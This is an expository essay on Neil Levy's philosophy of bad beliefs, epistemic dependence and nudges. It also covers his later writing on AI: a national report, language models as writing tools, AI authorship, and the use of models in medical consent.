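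Ema Sullivan-Bissett finds the book persuasive overall, but in her review *Believing badly ain't so bad* (2022) she suggests that the altered answers may instead have changed people's minds, so that they were correctly reporting a new opinion without realising it was new. In that case, their opinions may have been detailed but unstable. On either reading, people ended up defending a policy for reasons that had nothing to do with how they first came to support it.

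Another study that Levy cites, by Geoffrey Cohen (2003), found that people's attitudes to a welfare policy depended more on which party they thought supported it than on what it contained. For someone who trusts a party, its support is evidence that the policy is good. But people who only wanted to side with their party would have answered the same way, so the result can't show that the participants were responding to evidence.

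### Epistemic pollution

People decide whom to trust using cues such as qualifications, track record, agreement with others and signs of shared values. These cues are useful only if they are hard to fake. Levy calls it "epistemic pollution" when misleading cues fill the environment. Sullivan-Bissett lists some of his examples, including journals that look scholarly but exist to collect fees, and people who imitate the marks of expertise without being experts. Real science adds to the problem when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished or publish findings that nobody can repeat. Levy thinks that sorting reliable sources from unreliable ones is too hard to expect of ordinary people.

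This defence covers people who are deceived, but not those who deceive them. Exxon spent heavily on promoting a story about the climate that it knew to be false. *Bad social norms rather than bad believers* draws a similar distinction between those who pollute the epistemic environment because they have too little reason to be truthful and those who acquire false beliefs by deferring to others in the usual way.

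Many readers will feel they can tell a real expert from a fake. Levy replies that they are less likely than most people to be fooled because they belong to good networks and defer to others in them. Sullivan-Bissett asks what could count as a counterexample to this explanation, since any success by a careful thinker can be attributed to her network.

One way to test Levy's view is to check whether bad intellectual habits predict bad beliefs. Marco Meyer, Mark Alfano and Boudewijn de Bruin found that people who scored higher on a scale of such habits were more likely to accept misinformation about Covid. Levy suspects that the scale mostly picked out people who enjoy giving provocative answers to surveys. He may be right, but this is only a suspicion, and without that explanation the finding counts against his view.

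If the environment is the main problem, teaching people to think critically will do only a little good. Levy would rather make it harder for people without expertise to pass as experts. Dutilh Novaes thought this naive because the polluters would resist so strongly. Levy replied that he too is "deeply pessimistic" about how much such measures will achieve. He also admitted that he should have said more about people whom doctors and officials have ignored or exploited. Their distrust is often rational, and institutions would have to treat them better to earn their trust.

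Levy continues this line of work in two later papers, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) and *Mind the Guardrails* (2026), which he wrote with R. Varley. The novice/expert problem is how someone who knows little about a subject can choose between people who claim to be experts in it. Levy defines experts as people who are much more reliable about a field than others because they have far greater abilities or far more evidence. A novice who tries to settle a dispute between experts by examining their arguments is therefore likely to fail.

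### Do people believe what suits them?

Dan Williams, another contributor to the symposium, thinks Levy portrays bad believers as more rational than they are. Williams points out that a voter who is wrong about climate change suffers almost no harm from the mistake, and may gain a lot from agreeing with her own side. He thinks this explains why people who are shrewd in most of life become so unreasonable about politics.

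Levy denies that politics is special. People overestimate how well they understand all kinds of things, because they rely on knowledge that other people have, and we notice it more in politics because we pay more attention there. He also agrees that people can hold a bad belief only if it does little immediate harm, since otherwise they would soon notice that something was wrong. The two accounts disagree over whether people are also drawn to the answer they would like to be true, and Kahan's experiment with the tables suggests that they sometimes are.

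Stephen Gadsby argues that many of the processes behind belief are neither rational nor irrational. For instance, people are more inclined to believe a statement they have heard several times. Levy thinks even this is reasonable, because a claim with many sources is more likely to be true and familiarity is a rough guide to the number of sources. It is a better guide when someone hears a rumour from five different neighbours than when they see one advertisement five times.

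### When the authorities are wrong

If it is rational to defer to the authorities, it seems rational to defer to bad ones. Williams gives the example of a society whose authorities endorse white supremacy. He also mentions Mary Wollstonecraft, who looks irrational on Levy's account because she rejected the view, held by educated people of her time, that women were intellectually inferior.

Levy accepts much of this. He thinks ordinary people in such societies often have good evidence for what they believe, partly because oppression produces it. People who are denied an education will seem ignorant, and poor people crowded into slums will, Levy says, seem dirty and grasping. But he doesn't accept that Wollstonecraft was irrational. He says she was in an unusual position, in which accepted opinion rightly counted for less with her than with most women.

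He adds that oppressed people are generally better placed to see through such ideas, because they have less reason to believe that the people spreading the ideas mean well. Following the philosopher Charles Mills, he suggests that segregation allowed Black Americans to develop their criticisms together, while white women were more isolated from one another.

This explains why dissent is rare, but it gives people little help in deciding when to dissent. Wollstonecraft had to judge for herself that the authorities were unreliable about women, and many cranks make the same judgement about doctors. In science, other experts can often settle whether the authorities are wrong. In 1985 a British team reported a hole in the ozone layer that the accepted theory had ruled out. A NASA satellite had already recorded the low readings, but its software had discarded them as errors, and a NASA physicist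 found them when he went back to check. Anyone who trusted the experts the year before would have been wrong, but no amateur could have done better. Moral and political authorities have no comparable way of finding their mistakes.

Kathleen Murphy-Hollies and Chiara Caporuscio object that, on this view, luck determines whether a person starts out with reliable sources. Levy agrees. He argues that people can control what they believe only in the light of what they already believe, so it is hard to hold them responsible for getting things wrong. He regards that as a point in favour of the theory, which is consistent with his position in *Hard Luck*.

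### Nudges as recommendations

A nudge changes how a choice is presented so that people are more likely to pick one option, while leaving the others open. Critics complain that nudges bypass people's reasoning. In *Nudges in a post-truth world* (2017), Levy defended only "nudges to reason", which make people more responsive to evidence. Later, in *Bad Beliefs*, he defended nudges in general. He argued that a typical nudge is a kind of testimony because it implicitly recommends an option, which gives people a reason to choose it.

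When an employer enrols new staff in a pension scheme and lets them opt out, most stay in. The usual explanation is that they can't be bothered to fill in the form. Levy thinks they take the default as a recommendation from someone who knows about pensions and considers this a sensible balance between income now and income in retirement. Nobody would call it irrational to take the same advice from a well-informed colleague.

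Some employees will never have opened the letter, so they can't be following a recommendation they haven't noticed. If Levy is right about the rest, they should be quicker to opt out when they distrust their employer, whereas trust should make little difference if the explanation is laziness.

Levy's best evidence comes from a 2005 study of lung specialists described by Sullivan-Bissett. When the researchers asked one group whether they would order a CT scan for a patient, 54 per cent said yes. They told another group that a scan had already been ordered but not yet done, and only 29 per cent cancelled it. Other researchers have called this a bias, arguing that only the patient's condition should matter. Levy replies that another doctor's decision to order the scan is evidence about what the patient needs.

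Sullivan-Bissett agrees with Levy about the scan but not about elections, where candidates gain a small advantage from being first on the ballot. Levy says that voters treat the top position as a recommendation, since the first item on a list, such as the lead story on the news, is often the most important. She answers that ballot position is almost worthless as evidence and doesn't reflect a knowledgeable colleague's judgment. She seems to be right. A habit that is useful elsewhere can mislead voters here, and those who know that the order is alphabetical have no good reason to be influenced by it.

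Levy also uses his account of nudges to answer the charge that managing people's sources of belief is paternalistic. If nudges are recommendations, a government that uses them gives people evidence and leaves them to respond to it. Rie Iizuka and Chie Kobayashi reply that a nudge should also be transparent, so that people can judge whether it serves their own idea of a good life. Levy thinks the purpose of a nudge is usually obvious, as it is with pensions, and that nudges are no less transparent than other recommendations.

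But ordinary recommendations can be self-serving too. An employer might choose a default contribution because it is cheap for the firm, and trusting it as honest advice would leave staff worse off. Levy conceded that he had neglected the question of who designs nudges, and said that the people with most reason to be suspicious should be involved.

### Thinking with others

Many philosophers count intellectual autonomy, or thinking for oneself, as a virtue. They usually add that an autonomous thinker doesn't ignore other people and knows when to defer. In *Against Intellectual Autonomy* (2023), Levy asks readers to imagine a planet where philosophers praise the virtue of "shouting down". Those philosophers explain that the virtue means refusing to listen to the right people at the right time, and that most of the time it requires listening politely. Levy thinks "autonomy" is almost as bad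 a name, and that it encourages people who reject expert opinion and tell everyone to do their own research.

He prefers "intellectual interdependence", a term he takes from the philosopher Heather Battaly. It means being disposed to think with other people and consult them. Before believing what she hears, someone with this virtue considers whether it is plausible and whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning. She also speaks up when she knows something that others don't.

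Battaly thinks people need both virtues, autonomy and interdependence. Her example is someone who firmly believes there is intelligent life on other planets, when nobody knows whether there is. She says this person is too autonomous but does not lack interdependence, because there is no reliable source to consult. Levy has a good answer, which is that the only way to find out that nobody knows is to listen to astronomers and biologists.

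A better argument for autonomy is that groups need some independent thinkers. In *Culturing Belief*, Levy describes a game in which people take turns to draw a ball from an urn and bet on whether most of the balls are red or white. They know that one colour outnumbers the other by three to one, and they can see earlier bets but not earlier draws. Suppose most of the balls are white, but the first two players happen to draw red and bet on red. The third player draws white. She can infer two red draws from the bets and has seen only one white, so she rationally bets on red as well. Everyone after her does the same, and the group grows increasingly confident of the wrong answer. A few stubborn players who bet on their own draw would help prevent this.

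Levy accepts that groups benefit from dissent, but thinks it is most useful when institutions such as anonymous peer review shape it. He regards such criticism as another way of thinking with other people.

Battaly also imagines a place where liars greatly outnumber honest people, and suggests that it might be best to be a loner there. Levy replies that a loner would avoid some falsehoods without learning any truths, and that nobody could discover that she was in such a place without relying on others. But avoiding falsehoods has some value, and the polluted environments in *Bad Beliefs* are somewhat like Battaly's. A person surrounded by bad sources who suspended judgement about everything would have fewer bad beliefs than one who deferred. Suspending judgement doesn't always help much in practice, since a parent who does so about a vaccine still has to decide whether the child gets it.

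## What Levy has written about AI and reliance on tools

Levy's work on AI consists of a committee's report, three blog posts, a three-page paper on authorship, a paper with two colleagues on medical consent, and part of a book with the philosopher J. Adam Carter. Some of his work on consciousness also bears on machines. Most of this work applies to AI his earlier views about depending on other people.

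### The 2019 report

Australia's National Science and Technology Council asked ACOLA to study how AI might change the economy and what laws, skills and infrastructure the country would need. Levy and the computer scientist Toby Walsh co-chaired the group of seven who wrote the report. The Chief Scientist launched it in July 2019, according to ACOLA's *Human Intelligence the key to the Artificial Intelligence age* (2019).

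Walsh, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *The effective and ethical development of artificial intelligence*, expected AI to improve medical treatment, give early warning of bushfires and make dangerous jobs safer. They named technological unemployment and lethal autonomous weapons as global risks. They wanted a national strategy, better digital infrastructure for remote areas, public education about AI, and an independent body to bring together government, universities and industry. They thought existing human rights and privacy law could cover much of what AI does, and that governments should change the law only where necessary. These are the group's conclusions, and most are too general to reveal much about Levy's own views.

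The group considered only narrow AI, systems that each handle one kind of problem. Their example was AlphaZero, which had taught itself chess and Go but couldn't translate English into Mandarin or read an X-ray. They left out programs with the full range of human abilities, which they expected to be "many decades or even centuries" away if they came at all. General-purpose models now translate, write software and analyse images, so the estimate already looks far too long.

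### Writing with a language model

A language model, such as ChatGPT, is a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce text itself. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, some academics suggested that such models could write their literature reviews and leave them free for more creative work. In *AI As A Writing Tool*, a blog post apparently from 2023, Levy found the idea tempting. He sometimes has to restate points from his earlier papers, and only the rules against self-plagiarism stop him from pasting them in.

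He also had a philosophical reason to be sympathetic. He calls himself a proponent of extended cognition, by which he means that people offload much of their thinking onto the world, whatever the mind itself consists of. This claim is weaker than the extended mind thesis he adopted in 2007.

But Levy doubts that anyone can separate the routine part of writing from the creative part. When he summarises ideas he thought he knew well, he sometimes notices a connection or a confusion he had missed, which changes the paper. For example, a philosopher summarising two debates about blame for the tenth time might realise that the two sides mean different things by "control", and that might be the best idea in her paper. If a model had written the summary, she would probably have skimmed the fluent text without noticing the difference.

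Levy says he could not have come up with some of his hypotheses without first working through the literature, and that this work also teaches a general skill of finding one's way around a debate. Academics who learned that skill before language models existed lose less by handing the work over to them, but he suggests that everyone else may need to do it themselves for a while.

Levy's evidence is his own experience of writing, which is plausible but can't replace a comparison of students who do and don't use the tools. The advantage he describes is also temporary, since academics trained without language models will eventually retire. Levy nevertheless expected the benefits to be "probably" much greater than the drawbacks. For example, a model can produce several versions of a thought in seconds, and comparing them may give the writer a new idea. Whether he is right depends partly on whether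 universities still make students do some of the dull work.

Levy also wrote in this post that he was "pretty unconcerned by the apocalyptic scenarios that preoccupy some people". He worried much more about jobs, especially those that need the most training, and imagined bricklayers overtaking barristers in pay and status. He gave no argument against the scenarios, and said later in the post that he didn't know whether human obsolescence was a real threat. His later papers on authorship and medical consent don't return to the subject.

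### Which skills to keep

Levy leads the Expanding Autonomy project, with Carter as co-investigator. The universities of Oxford and Glasgow launched the project in September 2022. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Epistemic Autonomy*, its central puzzle is how people can govern their own thinking while relying on others for most of what they know. In March 2025 the project opened a free online course that covers ChatGPT as a way of "outsourcing" thought.

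In *Outsourcing Without Fear?*, a post for the project's blog series, Levy asked which abilities people should keep. He started from a thought experiment by the philosopher Michael Lynch, in which people come to depend on information networks even more than they do now, and then the networks fail. Nobody can predict what such a world would demand, so it seems sensible to preserve general-purpose abilities. By this test, an implant that translates Sanskrit would be harmless, and one that does calculus would be acceptable if its owner still did other mathematics unaided. Reviewing a literature seems worth keeping, given what Levy had written about it, unless students can practise the same skill in another way.

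Levy then questioned the test. If today's networks collapsed for a long time, most people would die no matter how fit their minds were, because they depend on the networks for food and water. The members of Franklin's Arctic expedition starved in an area that the local Netsilik people considered rich in resources. Like the European corn-eaters in *Bad Beliefs*, they lacked knowledge that others had built up over generations. Levy concluded that building redundancy into the networks makes more sense than relying on them less.

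This is good advice for power cuts, but a language model is more likely to give a wrong answer than to stop running. Somebody has to be able to notice the error, and a second model is a poor backup if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Levy also left open whether people ought to keep some abilities even if they would manage perfectly well without them.

### Can a language model be an author?

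In 2023 the journal *Critical Care* corrected the byline of an article whose authors had used ChatGPT. In *Correction to: Can artificial intelligence help for scientific writing?*, Salvagno, Taccone and Gerli (2023) listed only their own three names and took full responsibility for the text. Their publisher's policy was that authors must be accountable, which a language model can't be. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), an influential adviser to journals, gave much the same reason that year for excluding AI tools from authorship.

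Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, interprets the responsibility COPE requires of authors as answerability, the ability to explain and stand behind what one has asserted. He agrees that AI systems aren't answerable for papers, but objects that many human co-authors aren't either. Researchers already ask language models to raise objections to an argument and then rebut them, and a person who did this well could earn co-authorship at some reputable journals. If that person needn't be able to answer for the whole paper, COPE's reason for excluding the model looks weak.

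Levy tests this against the rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). As *Use of artificial intelligence tools in the publishing process* (2026) quotes them, an author must:

- contribute substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data;
- draft the work or review it critically for important intellectual content;
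- approve the final version;
- agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, in ensuring that someone properly investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

Levy's summary of the first condition leaves out the data, which makes the rules look harsher on statisticians than they are. He mainly criticizes the fourth condition. In what philosophers of science call "radically collaborative" research, each contributor knows only part of the work, and often nobody understands both the overall argument and every component. Some scientific models have developed over so many years that no one can now trace how they developed, so no one can fully answer for results that depend on them.

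Levy offers journals three options for deciding who counts as an author. They could drop the accountability requirement and count anyone who makes a substantial intellectual contribution. They could enforce the requirement strictly and create a second tier of "authorship-lite" for contributors who can't vouch for the whole paper. Or they could ask each author to answer only for their own contribution.

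Suppose researchers test a blood pressure drug at forty hospitals. The lead author designs the trial and writes most of the paper. A statistician works out how to handle patients who drop out, but knows little about the drug. A doctor at one hospital notices a side effect that the questionnaire misses and gets the questionnaire changed. A language model points out that the drug might seem to work only because the sickest patients left the trial, and the team runs another analysis to check.

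| Contributor | Accountability dropped | Accountable for the whole paper | Accountable for own part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead author | Author | Author only if she can vouch for the statistics | Author |
| Statistician | Author | Second tier | Author |
| Site doctor | Author | Second tier | Author |
| Language model | Author | Not an author | Not an author |

If the lead author can't vouch for the statistics, the paper has no author under the strict rule. Levy accepts that this might lead people to care less about authorship, and thinks that may not be a bad thing. He doesn't say whether the model would get second-tier credit, although his description of that tier would include it.

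He doesn't choose between the options either. Levy was firmer at the end of *AI Authorship*, the January 2024 blog post that preceded the paper, where he said it seemed "arbitrary" to require responsibility of machines when journals don't require it of humans. By May he had added the third option, which he calls the least revisionary and which still excludes AI. The paper's title therefore overstates its conclusion, since authorship may still require accountability for one's own part of a paper, even if not for the whole.

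Levy also considers a weaker reading of the ICMJE's fourth condition, under which an author only has to be able to get problems investigated. He rejects it because a research coordinator who took no part in the research could do that. But an author has to meet all four conditions, and such a coordinator would fail the first. The weaker reading also fits the rule's history. According to *Authorship*, a set of reflections from a network of journal editors, the ICMJE added the condition in 2013 because some authors could not or would not answer questions about possible misconduct. A doctor who can't follow the statistics can still promise to help find out what went wrong, whereas a language model can't make a promise that anyone could hold it to. On this reading, the fourth condition excludes the model but few human authors, although some of them may still fail the second condition because they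 can't usefully review the rest of the paper.

The third option needs a similar explanation of what the model lacks. The model could probably explain well why patients who drop out matter, so an ability to explain isn't enough to distinguish it from the statistician. In the *Editors’ statement on the responsible use of generative AI technologies* (2023), a group of journal editors had already conceded that AI may be able to explain how an article came about, but said it lacks moral responsibility, which only persons can have. Levy can't easily use this answer, since he argued in *Hard Luck* that no person has moral responsibility either. He needs another difference, such as the fact that the statistician will remember her commitment next year and has a reputation to lose.

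### Moral status without consciousness

Another 2024 paper by Levy, *Consciousness ain't all that*, is mainly about what gives any being moral status, but it also matters for AI. Most philosophers think phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience such as what pain is like for the creature in pain, contributes a great deal to whether a being matters morally. Levy objects that many arguments for this view assume what they set out to prove, and that the view can't explain apparent differences in moral status between species and within them. He wants philosophers to take seriously the alternative that moral status depends on functional properties, roughly what a mind can do. Felt experience might then be enough for a being to matter morally, but not necessary.

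If this is right, a machine that feels nothing could still matter morally. The obvious objection is that nothing seems to go well or badly *for* such a system, however capable it is. But the view fits Levy's earlier work on responsibility, where he also focused on the role information plays in a mind and set aside inner experience.

### Language models and medical consent

Before an operation, a patient usually has one conversation with a doctor and then signs a form. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, compare this with buying a house, where people consult relatives, websites and a lawyer. They propose that a patient discuss her goals with a doctor, then talk to a language model at home for as long as she likes. The model would write the doctor a report on her questions and anything she seemed to misunderstand. The doctor would discuss those points with her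 before asking for her consent.

They expect the model to help patients clarify their values as well as give them information. A patient may say she wants to "stay independent" without having considered whether she would accept a riskier operation for a better chance of managing stairs. Answering the model's questions could help her make that value precise enough to guide a decision. She might also ask it things she would be embarrassed to raise with a busy surgeon.

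The questions risk steering her. If the model always mentions length of life before quality of life, it may suggest a ranking she wouldn't have chosen. People also tend to give computers' recommendations too much weight. Allen and colleagues reply that doctors steer patients too, partly under the influence of drug companies and payment systems, and that a hospital can audit a model more easily than a doctor. This is true of the model's outputs, since auditors can ask it the same question a thousand times with small changes.

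Deciding what the auditors should look for is harder. If patients who use the model choose differently from those who don't, it may have manipulated them or helped them understand. One sign of help that Allen and colleagues list is that patients choose complex treatments more often. But they also worry that commercial interests could lead a model to favour lucrative procedures, and those will often be the complex ones. Their other suggestions are better, such as checking whether patients can explain a choice in terms of their own values and still endorse it later.

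They also discuss "autonomy atrophy", the possibility that doctors and patients will get worse at these conversations if they rely on a model. They answer, as Levy had in both of his posts on tools, that Plato recorded the same fear about writing, and that writing turned out to be worth the harm to people's memories. The comparison is limited because a notebook holds what its owner put in it, whereas a model selects what to tell the patient and in what order. *Accountability for large language models in health care* (2026) argues this point and warns that such framing is more powerful when an answer is confident and seems complete. It recommends telling patients that AI is shaping the information and deciding in advance who is responsible if the framing leads to a bad decision.

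### *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others*

Carter and Levy published *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others* with MIT Press in October 2026, in print and as a free download. Its thesis, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'How We Govern Our Minds Through Others'*, is that epistemic autonomy worth valuing requires dependence on other people and on tools. Epistemic autonomy means governing one's own beliefs and inquiries. In 2023 Levy had wanted to replace talk of intellectual autonomy with talk of interdependence, but in the book he and Carter keep the term and argue that autonomy never required independence. The book's topics include AI, nudges, group work and technology that hijacks attention.

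Even if the thesis is right, people still need to know how far to trust a particular tool. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, discusses the view that people should let a reliable AI system's verdict completely replace their own reasons. To see the argument for this view, suppose a system reads 95 scans in 100 correctly and a doctor reads 90. If she overrules the system whenever she disagrees, her final answers are just her own, so she still gets only 90 right.

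Lange rejects complete replacement. An AI system rarely shows the hesitation that might warn people about a human expert, its success encourages users to assume it has already considered whatever they know, and it may give them no reasons to put in place of their own. He thinks users should treat its output as strong evidence and defer by default, but withhold or reconsider their trust when:

- the question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable;
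- there are signs of bias or repeated error;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user knows something relevant that the system probably didn't take into account.

Lange's argument shows that Carter and Levy's thesis needs limits, but it doesn't refute the thesis, because Lange isn't against dependence. Levy's own account of bad beliefs also supports limiting it. A language model can write like an expert whether or not it is right, so it could easily add to what Levy calls epistemic pollution.

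Levy's work also creates a problem for Lange. If novices can't judge between experts, as Levy argues, most of them can't tell when an AI system is biased or handling a case it isn't suited to. Even for professionals, Lange's rule may preserve less skill than he hopes, because a doctor who defers by default will get little practice at spotting the exceptions. Institutions such as hospitals can catch some errors by testing a system on their own patients and not using it where it does badly, so that each doctor doesn't have to repeat the test. But they can't catch every error, since the doctor may be the only one who knows that the shadow on a patient's scan comes from an operation last month.
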